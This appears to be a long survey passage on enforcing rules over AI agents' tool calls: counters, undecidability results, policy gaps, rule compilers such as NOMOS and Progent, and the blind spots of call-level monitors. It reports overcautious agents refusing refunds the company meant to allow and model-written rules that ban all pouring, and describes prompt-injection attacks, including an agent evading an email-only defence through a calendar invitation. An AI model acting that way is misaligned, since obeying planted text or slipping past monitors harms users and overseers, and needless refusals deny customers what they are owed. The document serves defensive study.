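One of Ray's example policies limits how much an agent may transfer to any one recipient in a day. Suppose that the cap is 1,000 dollars. The gate keeps a counter for each combination of recipient and day, starting at zero. When the agent proposes a transfer, the gate adds the amount to the counter's value and allows the transfer if the sum is at most 1,000. Here are four proposals to pay a supplier called Hartwell on the same day:

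| Proposed transfer | Total so far | Total with this transfer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 400 | Allow |
| 500 | 400 | 900 | Allow |
| 200 | 900 | 1,100 | Block |
| 100 | 900 | 1,000 | Allow |

The blocked transfer of 200 leaves the counter at 900, because the gate records only actions that take effect. The final transfer brings the total to 1,000, so the gate will block any further payment to Hartwell that day. The gate keeps a separate counter for each recipient on each day, so it never needs to reset one.

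The date has to come from a trusted clock. If the agent supplied the date as an argument of the transfer, it could label today's payment with tomorrow's date and start a fresh counter.

Within this model the gate makes no errors, but the model may differ from what the company meant. Suppose Hartwell also has an account under the name HW Trading. The gate keeps two counters, one for each account, so the agent can pay the supplier 2,000 dollars in a day. If the company meant to limit payments to each supplier, the gate has missed a violation. Better arithmetic wouldn't prevent this, because the transfer request doesn't show who owns the account. The gate can also block payments the company meant to allow. If several small suppliers collect their money through one payment company, they share a counter, and the gate may block a payment to one because of payments to the others.

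The company could give the gate a register that assigns each account to a supplier and have it count by supplier. This closes the gap if the register is complete. Ray's theorem applies to the new gate too, but it now guarantees the cap only for suppliers as the register records them. If someone opens a third account for Hartwell and nobody records the owner, the agent can exceed the cap again.

Returned payments also complicate the cap. If Hartwell sends back 400 of the 900 dollars, the counter stays at 900, and the gate still blocks the transfer of 200. This is an error if the cap applies to net rather than gross payments, in which case the counter must be able to go down as well as up. The gate can easily subtract returned payments, but a counter that can decrease can make the rules much harder to analyse in advance.

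### Analysing rules before using them

An administrator may want to know whether a set of rules can ever block anything, because a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray proved that no algorithm can answer this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero.

The proof uses Minsky machines, which are simple computers with two counters and a list of instructions. Each instruction either adds one to a counter or checks whether a counter is zero and, if not, subtracts one. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will eventually halt. Ray translates each machine into a set of rules. Every time the agent performs an action called `tick`, the checker carries out the machine's next instruction, and reaching the halt instruction counts as a violation. The rules therefore forbid something exactly when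 the machine halts, so no algorithm can always determine whether a rule will ever apply. Enforcing the rules is still easy, because the checker only has to carry out one instruction per tick.

Ray also identifies a restricted class of rules for which an algorithm can always find the answer. In this class, counters may only go up, and a rule may compare a counter with a fixed number but not with another counter. A rule that counts separately for each recipient may use only the count for the current action's recipient. For such rules, the question is in PSPACE, meaning that a computer can answer it with memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, although the time needed may grow exponentially.

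The spending cap shows why the restrictions help. A total above 1,000 can never come back down, so the analysis can treat all such totals as one case. With whole-dollar amounts, this leaves 1,002 cases: the totals from 0 to 1,000, and "more than 1,000". The analysis also needs to consider only one recipient, because if some sequence of transfers can break the cap, the transfers to one recipient can break it on their own.

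Besides caps, the class covers quotas, rules that require a login before access, and rules that forbid sending anything after the user revokes permission. It excludes rules that compare two counters, such as "never pay supplier A more than supplier B". Ray notes that allowing such comparisons can make the question undecidable again, even if the counters only go up.

Basin and colleagues examined how to decide whether a monitor can enforce a given policy, given the events it can prevent. An algorithm can decide this for policies that a finite-state machine can describe, and the problem is PSPACE-complete. No algorithm can decide it for every policy in the context-free languages, a richer class that can express nested structures such as matching brackets.

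### When the action is itself a program

Many agents can write and run programs, so a single tool call may contain a script that sends emails, changes files and makes payments. A gate that checks only this call has to allow or block the whole series of actions based on the script's text.

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, limits such judgments. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how they are written, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) restates the theorem for sequences of actions, because the original concerns the results that programs return, and a program can do harm without ever returning a result.

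The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. For any program *M* and input *w*, one can write a script that simulates *M* on *w*, without any outside effect, and then deletes the customer database. The script deletes the database if and only if *M* halts on *w*. No checker can therefore always tell from a script's text whether it would delete the database, because such a checker could also determine whether any program halts.

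Such scripts can be short and readable. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so any test of practical length will find nothing wrong, but certifying the program as harmless would require proving the conjecture. In general, running a program for long enough will reveal any forbidden action it takes, but no method can certify every program that never takes one.

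*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to the statement "this agent stays within its refund limit". No analysis of a program's text can decide, for every program, whether that statement is true. Yet the counter in the previous example enforces a very similar limit without error, because it checks each payment when the agent proposes it and doesn't need to predict anything. Since the counter decides before the payment goes through, it also avoids the paper's objection that monitors observe effects only after they have happened, when the damage may already be done. Amer and colleagues proved that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly if it observes every action and can stop each one.

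Hamlen and colleagues compared three enforcement methods by the policies each can enforce. Analysis before a program runs can enforce exactly those policies that an algorithm can decide, such as "the program halts within 100 steps". Monitoring can enforce some policies that are undecidable in advance, such as the rule that a program must never write to the part of the disk from which the computer starts. The monitor intervenes when the program is about to write there. In principle, a monitor that also has the program's text can do everything that advance analysis can, by running the analysis when the program is loaded.

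The third method is to rewrite the program before running it, which can work where monitoring fails. In an example from Hamlen and colleagues, an untrusted program must behave exactly as it would if a certain secret file didn't exist. A monitor can't enforce this, because it would have to compare the program's behaviour with what the program would have done without the file. A rewriter can enforce it by changing the program so that directory listings omit the file. This doesn't affect the program's behaviour if it would have ignored the file, and otherwise makes it behave as if the file didn't exist. An agent's designer could similarly remove the payment record from the data that the scheduling agent receives. The day of the meeting then couldn't depend on the record, so nobody would have to detect the leak.

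Monitoring can also fail because a violation becomes apparent too late. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. When a program declares that it has finished, the service gives the resource to another program. If the first program later uses the resource again, the monitor can detect that the declaration was false, but two programs already have access. To prevent this, the monitor would have had to predict the first program's future behaviour at the time of the declaration, which is as hard as the halting problem.

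A script can cause a similar problem by writing another script. Amer and colleagues point out that some harmful programs perform only ordinary operations, such as writing a file, and the harm lies in the contents. Suppose an agent writes a file called `cleanup.sh`, which a scheduled job runs at night. To decide whether to allow the file, a monitor must again predict a program's behaviour from its text. If the monitor also covers the scheduled job, it can check each action when the job attempts it.

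### Restricted languages and cautious checks

Rice's theorem is about all programs in a general-purpose language, but a company doesn't have to let its agent run all of them. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) applies the theorem to agents with unrestricted access to languages such as Python. A company could limit its agent to a language without open-ended loops, in which every program halts after a number of steps that can be calculated from its text. A checker can then decide whether a program performs a forbidden action on a given input by running it in isolation. A plain call to `send_email` is simpler still, because it contains no program. Amer and colleagues add that restricting how programs are written helps the checker only if it also limits what the programs can compute.

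A time limit also makes the question decidable, but not necessarily quick to answer. A checker can find out whether a program does something forbidden within an hour by running it in isolation for an hour. Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always much faster than this must sometimes make a mistake or decline to answer. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted, so any verdict that arrives well before the time limit is wrong.

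A cautious checker rejects every program it can't clear. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of enforcing "the program eventually halts" by accepting only programs that halt within 100 steps. This check never accepts a program that runs forever, but it rejects a harmless one that needs 101 steps. Schneider describes a more flexible arrangement, proof-carrying code, in which a program must come with a proof that it complies. Even a safe program can't run without one. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so whoever produces the program does most of the work.

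Amer and colleagues proved that if the policy is undecidable and the model can produce any text, every checker that catches all violations also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. The theorem doesn't establish how often those outputs occur, so false blocks may be rare in practice. For any fixed pattern of use, a checker could in principle store a long list of harmless programs that covers nearly all requests, allow those and block everything else. It would miss no violations and make very few false blocks, although no general procedure can compile such lists for every policy. Pérez-Acle's simulations tested checkers on 2.2 million random programs and on programs designed to defeat them, and the results also suggest that the difficult cases are mostly deliberate constructions.

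An attacker who controls what an agent writes can supply such constructions, but a cautious checker blocks anything it can't clear. It also blocks ordinary scripts with loops or inputs that are hard to analyse. A company can avoid blocking some of these scripts by running them under a monitor that checks each payment, email and file change as the script attempts it, as long as the script has no other way to cause such effects.

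## Can a written policy be turned into exact rules?

Ray's theorem assumes a policy that already settles whether every sequence of actions is allowed. A company's policy is usually a document in ordinary language, and somebody has to turn it into rules before a checker can apply it. A proof about the checker's code can show that the checker enforces those rules, but not that the rules express what the policy's writers meant.

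### Written policy and required policy

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, treat a policy as a function that takes a proposed tool call *a* and the current state *s* and returns "permit" or "deny". They distinguish the policy that the company's documents express, here *W* for "written", from the policy that the company actually needs, here *R* for "required". The policy gap is the set of cases in which the two disagree:

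*Gap(W,R)* = {*(a,s)* : *W(a,s)* ≠ *R(a,s)*}.

The policy gap differs from the semantic gap, which concerns the checker's view. A checker with a complete view and a perfect copy of *W* still gives the wrong verdict in every policy-gap case.

Choi and colleagues looked for such cases in τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop under a written policy. They examined the tasks that four leading models consistently failed and found three kinds of gap:

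- The airline's policy promises insured customers a refund if they cancel for health or weather reasons. An agent that takes this as a complete list refuses a customer whose plans have changed, although the required policy covers other unforeseen circumstances too.
- The shop's policy lets customers exchange an item for a different option of the same product. It omits the customer who received a broken chair and wants the same chair again.
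- The airline's policy offers compensation to customers who complain about a delay and want to change or cancel their flight. The required policy compensates them for the delay whether or not they want to change anything.

In all three examples, an agent that follows the policy documents is too strict. Choi and colleagues inferred the required policy from the benchmark's answer key, which contradicted those documents. Other researchers had treated the same contradictions as mistakes in the answer key and corrected it to match the documents. A company would have to ask the people responsible for the policy what they intended.

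In PolicyBank, a developer tests the agent before deployment and reports wrong decisions. A language model then uses these reports to revise a set of notes on when the agent may use each tool. On tasks with policy gaps, this method closed up to 82% of the distance to a human oracle, while earlier memory systems, which treated the written policy as correct, almost never succeeded. The method depends on the developer noticing wrong decisions.

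### Comparing a text with formal rules

Turning the text into formal rules, *F*, can introduce further errors. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes mutual entailment as the criterion for a correct translation. The text and the rules must authorise the same actions in every state the deployed system can reach. In the notation above, *W(a,s) = F(a,s)* for every reachable case. Rules that meet this criterion still contain every mistake in the text.

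According to the paper, nobody can check the criterion directly, because natural language is ambiguous at every level. The notation treats *W* as a function, but an ambiguous sentence doesn't determine a single function. For example, the airline policy in τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark, requires the customer's explicit confirmation before any action that updates the booking database. If an agent announces two changes and the customer answers "yes" once, the text doesn't specify whether the agent may make both. A person or a model has to choose a reading, so any automated test of agreement between text and rules is probabilistic.

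In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) use a language model to translate policy text into rules. They accept that this limit applies to their translator and state that its output carries no formal guarantee. Instead, they check that every requirement in the text has at least one rule and that every rule has a requirement to justify it.

The comparison is much easier when both sides are formal. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) tests hand-written clauses against a reference policy that already has an exact verdict on each of 600,000 possible requests. A clause passes only if the reference policy grants none of the requests that the clause matches. A 2014 laptop ran 55 of these checks, across five policies, in about a tenth of a second. Random testing would be a poor substitute. If 400 of the 600,000 requests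 contradict a clause, a random sample of 1,000 misses all of them about half the time.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three ways to weaken the criterion, all open research problems. Designers could fix a list of named predicates and their meanings, so that the text and the rules at least refer to the same things. They could restrict how people write the text or the rules, to judge more reliably whether the two agree. Or they could require a limit on how far each translator's rules may diverge from the text.

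### How NOMOS compiles a policy

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that relies on a fixed list of predicates. They tested it on τ²-bench's airline and retail policies. It works in five steps:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. A language model reads the clauses and proposes rules. It can only state when to block which tools, and it must choose the condition from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has 34 predicates for three areas of customer service, such as `cabin_is_basic_economy`. Because the model's answers vary, it repeats this step five times.
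3. A program applies static checks, which look for rules that can't work. It uses the list of tools and their arguments, a table of the tools that can change each predicate's answer, and a table of the arguments that each predicate needs.
4. The compiler keeps a combination of rule type, predicate and tool only if it appears in a majority of the five runs, and merges duplicates.
5. When the agent is running, a gate evaluates each proposed call against the finished rules, without using a model.

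A rule is either a prohibition, which blocks a tool while its predicate is true, or a precondition, which blocks a tool until its predicate is true. If a fact is missing, a prohibition lets the call through, while a precondition blocks it. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules more freely and sometimes reversed them, blocking the permitted case. In the current version, the chosen condition determines the type of rule, and this error has disappeared.

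People still write the vocabulary and the code that computes each predicate's answer. The model selects among meanings that someone has already made exact.

The gate relies only on tool results and the customer's messages, so an agent can't satisfy the confirmation rule by claiming that the customer agreed. Each confirmation covers one attempt at a change, so the agent must ask again before retrying, even if the attempt failed for a technical reason.

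The static checks found defects in 29 of the 79 rules that the model proposed for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the shop:

| Proposed rules | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Total from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Blocks the very tool that would satisfy it (repaired) | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation for merely reading data (repaired) | 5 | 0 |
| Needs an argument that the tool doesn't have (repaired or rejected) | 8 | 1 |
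| Has a condition that no available tool can satisfy (rejected) | 5 | 0 |
| Covers every tool and can't be narrowed (rejected) | 11 | 2 |
| **All structural defects** | **29** | **7** |
| Lost the vote | 3 | 1 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| **Finally enforced** | **10** | **5** |

The worst defect came from a harmless sentence in the shop's policy, which tells the agent to identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode, at the start of the conversation. The model proposed blocking every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two lookup tools that identify customers. Under that rule, the agent could never have identified a customer, so every tool would have stayed blocked. The compiler removed the two lookup tools from the rule and kept the rest.

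Yu and colleagues also ran the compiler on a separate set of proposals with all the checks switched off. Of the rules it produced, 8 of the 14 for airlines and 3 of the 5 for retail could never work. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake, so a better model may reduce the need for the checks without removing it. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses similar safeguards when it translates agents' instructions into Cedar, a rule language from AWS. A program checks the rules' syntax, whether they fit the available tools, and whether they contradict each other.

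### One clause from text to rule

Such checks can establish that a rule will work, but not that it is right. The airline's policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." From this, the model proposed blocking `update_reservation_flights` when `cabin_is_basic_economy` is true. The rule won the vote and passed the compiler's checks: the predicate is in the vocabulary, the tool exists and takes the reservation number the predicate needs, and no other rule contradicts this one.

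Suppose a customer with a basic economy ticket asks for a later flight. The agent looks up the reservation, and the gate records the cabin from the result. When the agent proposes the change, the gate blocks it and returns an error with the rule's identifier and the policy sentence the rule came from, so the agent can explain the refusal or try something else.

But the same tool also changes the cabin, and another clause of the policy lets basic economy customers upgrade if they keep their flights. The rule blocks these upgrades too. Yu and colleagues examined 15 such blocks and counted four as false. For the other 11, a model used as a judge gave reasons to refuse that the rule doesn't test, such as how the agent had presented the price.

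The independent rules that Yu and colleagues wrote by hand to measure violations contained the same mistake. Both sets of rules blocked the upgrades, so comparing them could not reveal the mistake. If both translators misread the same sentence, their agreement is weak evidence that either translation matches the text.

Yu and colleagues have another test for mistakes of meaning. They replay the rules over recorded conversations in which the agent had no gate, and count how often the rules would have blocked calls in conversations that ended successfully. A telephone company's policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. But the compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests when the bill was overdue, which is when the agent should send them. In the replay, the rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests, above the test's 90% alarm threshold.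 The replay didn't catch the mistake in the basic economy rule. The airline's rules together blocked 31 of 43 flight changes in successful conversations, mostly for lack of a fresh confirmation, which was below the threshold.

A compiled rule can also be weaker than the policy clause it came from. In one test, a travel assistant's policy allowed calendar events only if the user had asked for their title and participants, but the rule checked only that the user had asked for some change. When a user asked the agent to send an email, text planted by an attacker led it to add a hotel booking to the calendar, and the rule allowed the event. In another run on the same policy, the compiler chose a predicate that would have blocked it.

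### Effect on violations and task success

Yu and colleagues measured violations with their hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop, instead of the compiled ones. The agent used Gemma, a small open model with 26 billion parameters. With the gate, the share of its changes to airline data that broke at least one of these rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. For the shop, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The agent also made fewer changes on the airline tasks, 116 instead of 353, because the gate refused 226 attempts. On the shop tasks, it made about the same number of changes with and without the gate.

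These rates depend on how one reads the confirmation clause. If one "yes" covers all the changes the agent has announced, the rate without the gate falls from 66.3% to 36.8% for the airline and from 30.8% to 13.6% for the shop, even though the conversations and the policy text are the same. The gate still lowers the rates under this reading, to 2.6% for the airline and 5.3% for the shop.

To test their hand-written rules, Yu and colleagues had a leading commercial model judge 160 changes, a sample in which they deliberately overrepresented violations. The model received the clauses that the rules cover, but not the rules, and gave a verdict on 159 changes. It agreed with the rules on 51.6% of them. Of the 77 disagreements, 30 were factual errors by the model, such as treating a booking made 23 hours earlier as outside the 24-hour cancellation window. Three were violations that the rules had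 missed, and one remained unresolved. The other 43 came from different readings of the confirmation clause, which supports the view that ambiguity in the text is a large part of the problem.

On the airline and retail tasks, the gate did not clearly make the agent less useful. The share of airline tasks completed in a single attempt rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, though this difference could be chance. The share completed in all three attempts rose more clearly, from 23.0% to 37.0%. The benchmark scores the final state of the database, so a forbidden cancellation usually means a failed task. An agent that gets an error message instead can still recover. Retail success in a single attempt fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could also be chance.

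The gate reduced task completion more for some other assistants, which Yu and colleagues tested under policies they had written themselves. With no attack present, it lowered the share of completed tasks by 5.0 percentage points for the travel assistant and 8.3 for a banking assistant, though both differences could be due to chance. The share fell by 22.5 points for an assistant that handles email, calendars and files, and from 90.5% to 14.3% for an assistant on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The Slack rules allow the agent to write to a channel or open a link only if the user has named it, but ordinary Slack tasks often involve channels and links that the agent finds while reading. The same rules stopped every planted attack on the Slack assistant, whereas 70.5% succeeded without the gate.

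Most of the remaining violations on the airline and retail tasks involved clauses with no compiled rule or with a rule that didn't cover the right tool. The compiler found candidate rules in only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's twelve. All three remaining airline violations concerned baggage charges. Of the 40 in retail, 21 fell under two clauses that had no rule, one on which card may receive a refund and one on exchanging an item for an identical item. Another five came from changing an order without looking it up first. The other 14 involved missing confirmations, mostly because the confirmation rule didn't cover changes to the customer's address.

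Choi and colleagues also use the exchange clause as an example of a policy gap. Yu and colleagues' hand-written rules count every exchange for an identical item as a violation, as the text suggests, but in Choi and colleagues' version the required policy allows such an exchange when the item is defective. A compiler that captured the clause perfectly would therefore stop customers from exchanging a broken chair for an identical one.

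Some requirements could not be turned into exact rules. The airline's agent must list the details of a change before asking for confirmation, but the rules can't check whether a free-text message lists them. Other systems, such as *Sapien* (2026), use a model to check such conditions.

### Rules written by hand

A company can avoid the compiler's mistakes by writing its own rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language for writing them. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. One example requires the user to approve any money transfer for which `is_to_family_member` is false. The rule is exact, but someone still has to write the code that decides who counts as family. Likewise, a rule for a household robot needs someone to list the things that may get wet, which include houseplants but not laptops.

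Wang and colleagues wrote rules for a robot from descriptions of the hazards in the test. With these rules, the robot carried out none of the dangerous instructions, and its success on safe instructions fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. But a rule can also flag actions that fit the description of a hazard and do no harm. One of their rules for a programming agent covered a way of loading stored data that can run hidden code. It flagged all 24 programs of this type that the agent tried to run. Wang and colleagues inspected them and found that all were harmless.

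They also had o1, an older OpenAI model, write the rules. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky programs and prevented five of eight traffic violations by a self-driving car. Some rules were too narrow. A rule meant to protect critical configuration files covered only the files named in the examples, and a speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Other rules were too broad. When asked to prevent unsafe pouring of liquids, o1 banned all pouring, including watering plants.

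*Agenra*, whose core is formally proved, also relies on hand-written rules. Its main example shows how a correct core can enforce an incomplete policy. In that example, an agent should send Alice the public fields of a confidential report, at most once. The original policy requires that the text be classified as public, that the address come from a particular directory, and that the agent make no second attempt. The monitor enforces these rules, but the agent can still send Alice unrelated public text instead of the report's public fields.

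The paper therefore added a rule requiring the text to come from `Sanitize`, the tool that extracts the public fields. The agent could still run `Sanitize` on a document written by an attacker and send the result. Another rule, that the input to `Sanitize` must come from the original report, blocked this too and still allowed all six legitimate ways of completing the task. The proofs covered the core throughout but couldn't reveal either omission. The monitor can't enforce a missing requirement, but the paper suggests that an independent test of the task's outcome may reveal it.

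### How much of a policy can be exact?

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tried to count the requirements that ordinary program code can enforce. They first reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents. Of these, 61% gave the agent no explicit safety requirements, and another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only seven contained requirements precise enough to verify. Hong and colleagues analysed two of these, along with a medical benchmark for which they created a policy themselves:

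| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 51 | 42 |
| Voice assistant in a car (CAR-bench) | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records assistant (MedAgentBench) | 57 | 34 |
| **Total** | **126** | **93 (74%)** |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only simple measures. The most common was to compare a call's arguments with the database, for example to check that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Others changed the agent's surroundings so that a requirement became exact. For instance, a program can display a fixed confirmation question and record the answer, so that nobody has to interpret a conversation to find out whether the customer agreed.

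Hong and colleagues found four kinds of requirement that code probably can't enforce. Some concern tone, such as remaining neutral. Some forbid the agent from inventing information. Some prescribe the order of a conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip. Others depend on common sense. For example, an agent that may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it must decide what counts as asking.

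A company can replace such a requirement with a similar but exact one. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". This rule is easy to enforce, but it leaves a policy gap because it would turn away a customer who asks for "something for the trouble".

The 74% applies only to the policies that Hong and colleagues studied. They left out policies too vague to verify and sentences that only gave information. Language models wrote the medical policy, partly in response to a request for verifiable rules. Even so, 10 of its 34 enforceable requirements needed medical knowledge that the researchers didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. The researchers regard 74% as a lower bound for the policies in their study, since other techniques might enforce more. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count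 for policies that companies use, and the share there could well be lower.

### What a partial set of rules guarantees

Exact rules can be useful even if they cover only part of a policy. If a gate checks every booking and blocks those with more than five passengers, the agent can't make such a booking, even if an attacker has misled it. Hong and colleagues argue that a company facing a costly, irreversible mistake needs to know whether certain actions are impossible, not how rarely they happen. In their tests, the agent violated the enforceable requirements in 52% of airline tasks with GPT-4o and 20% with GPT-5. Adding the checks reduced the share to zero. Because the same checks defined the violations, this result follows from the design and is not evidence that the checks match the policy's meaning.

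The checks also didn't reduce the share of tasks the agents completed. On the car tasks, that share rose from 59% to 72%. On the airline tasks, it rose from 36% to 48% with GPT-4o and from 68% to 70% with GPT-5, though both differences could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped, since an agent that learns why a call failed can try a permitted alternative.

The strength of such a guarantee depends on the clause. "At most five passengers" refers to a number in the booking request, which leaves little room for the rule to differ from the text. A rule about insured cancellations depends on which reasons the insurance covers, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the list of those reasons.

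*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives three further arguments for explicit rules. People can explain a decision by pointing to the rule behind it. They can analyse the rules without waiting for an attack. They can also tighten the rules step by step, because if a change only removes permitted actions, everything that was impossible before remains impossible. A company can therefore start with a few important prohibitions and add others as it finds ones it missed.

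It isn't always obvious whether a change only removes permissions. In an example from *Agenra*, an agent is allowed to delete file B once and file A once, and the monitor uses the first permission on its list that fits. An administrator then makes what looks like a simple extension, letting the permission for B cover either file. If the agent now deletes A first, it uses up the extended permission and can't delete B, so a legitimate task fails. The agent can also delete A twice, which is forbidden.

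When a policy changes, a program can compare the old and new rules because both are formal. *Agenra* presents a method for proving that a change keeps every legitimate sequence of calls working, and tests it on 51 policy changes written for the test. The method approved all 21 changes that kept those sequences working and none of the 30 that broke any. An approved change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on emails to Alice from one to two breaks no legitimate sequence, but it lets the agent send her a second email.

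## What does a monitor miss when it reads only the tool call?

Exact rules need exact facts to test, and most agent monitors take those facts from the tool call. A call contains only a tool name, such as `reschedule_calendar_event`, and a few argument values. The rest of the effect depends on the tool's code, the stored data it works on and the default settings of the service behind it, so the same call can have many different effects.

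### How a call-level checker works

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical checker of this kind. Each of its rules allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on the arguments, such as a fixed value, a limit or a text pattern. When the agent proposes a call, Progent first checks the rules that forbid that tool, then those that allow it, and follows the first rule whose conditions hold. If no rule applies, it blocks the call and returns an error message.

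In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The list tells the agent to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user on Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, which is `alice`, the rule for Slack is:

allow `send_slack_msg` when `to = alice`, with any `body`.

One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. No rule allows `send_email`, so Progent blocks the forwarding, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

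A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An attacker's text could mislead this model too, so Progent checks each change with an SMT solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The solver looks for a call that the new rules would allow and the old rules would not. If there is none, the change takes effect at once. Otherwise, a person decides whether to approve it, or Progent follows a setting the user chose beforehand. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of the changes needed approval.

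Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant text in emails, files and web pages to redirect an agent. On ASB, a similar benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent still completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did without Progent. These results come from a lenient setting in which every change to the rules was approved automatically. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion of them, none of the attacks succeeded.

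Part of the benefit comes from checking a call's arguments as well as the tool's name. Another defence in the comparison removed whole tools that the task didn't seem to need. It stopped fewer attacks, because a tool that the task needs for one recipient remains available for every other recipient, and it also prevented more legitimate work.

Even so, the Slack rule restricts only the recipient, not the text. This is reasonable when the recipient is the user, but less so when it is a channel with many readers. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. For example, an attacker may persuade a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid ones, and that purchase has the same permitted form as any other. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent doesn't address attacks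 on the text an agent writes, because it checks only tool calls.

### Guests who don't appear in the call

A call to a calendar tool can leave out many details of the event it changes. Google offers its calendar to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* lists a new title, description, location and start time among the optional arguments for changing an event. A call that only moves a meeting needs little more than the event's identifier and the new time.

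Suppose a company requires the user's approval before an agent contacts anyone outside the company, and moving a meeting sends an update to its guests. On Monday, a planning meeting has only colleagues as guests. On Tuesday, an employee adds a client. The call that moves the meeting to Friday is the same on both days, so a monitor that reads only the call must be wrong on one of them. It would also need the guest list, which is stored in the calendar.

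Guests may still learn of a calendar change when notifications are turned off. Google (2018) announced that guests who don't use Google Calendar would always get an email when someone creates, changes or deletes an event, whatever the organiser chose in the app. Guests who do use it may get no email, but the event in their calendar still changes. Programs can turn notifications off with the `sendUpdates` setting, but Google warns that some emails may still go out if a program uses an older setting. To predict who will learn of a change, a checker may therefore need to know which interface the tool uses and which calendar software each guest has.

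An update can also add attachments to an event. These appear in the arguments, but a rule that checks only the tool's name would treat sharing a document the same as correcting a room number.

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, recorded what a program needs to know to determine whether an action affects anyone besides the user. The tools come from AgentDojo's simulated office, which has 24 of them. Fourteen only read data, and the other ten make changes:

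| What determines the action's reach | Tools |
|---|---|
| The tool alone: only the user | `create_file`, `append_to_file`, `delete_file`, `delete_email` |
| The tool alone: always someone else | `share_file` |
| The arguments | `send_email`, `create_calendar_event`, `add_calendar_event_participants` |
| The stored event | `reschedule_calendar_event`, `cancel_calendar_event` |

The call is enough for eight of the ten tools, but for the other two, Owiredu-Ashley's program had to look up the event and check its participants. The result affects the attack's grade, which runs from 0 for no harm to 6 for a chain of increasingly harmful actions. If an attacker gets the agent to move a meeting that concerns only the user, the grade is 2, because the user can move it back, but it rises to 4 if the meeting has outside guests.

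Some of the entries that need no lookup still depend on facts about this office. Owiredu-Ashley counts appending to a file as irreversible because the simulated drive keeps no earlier versions, and notes that the same action would be reversible on a drive that kept them. Reach can also vary, since text appended to a file on a company drive would reach a client who can already open that file. An email's arguments determine its recipients only if each address belongs to one person, which is not true of the mailing list in the office example.

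The same study recorded an attack that took the kind of indirect path Garfinkel warned about. One defence removed the email tool from an agent that used GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model. By AgentDojo's measure, the success rate of attacks fell from 40% to zero. But in one of the 55 runs with this defence, the agent contacted the attacker's address by inviting it to a calendar event. AgentDojo checked only for an email to that address, so it counted the run as a successful defence.

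One run is weak evidence of how often this happens, and three newer models in the study carried out none of the attacks even without a defence. The run still matters for interpreting success rates on AgentDojo, including Progent's, because those rates count only the effects the benchmark checks for. Owiredu-Ashley's program found the invitation by comparing the attacker's address with the arguments of every tool that makes changes. A deployed checker wouldn't have that address in advance, so it would need a rule about permitted recipients that covers calendar guests as well as email recipients.

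### What inspecting the arguments adds

A checker that examines arguments has to identify which of them matter. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) calls an argument authority-bearing if a different value could change the call's recipient, the resource it affects, or the identity or authority behind it. When an agent creates a calendar event, the participants are authority-bearing, while the date and description count as content. The paper's checker applies its strict check only to authority-bearing arguments, which it finds in a table declared with the tools. For tools without such a table, it infers each argument's role from its name and context. In a test on 150 arguments from six outside connectors, it missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones, which would have escaped the strict check.

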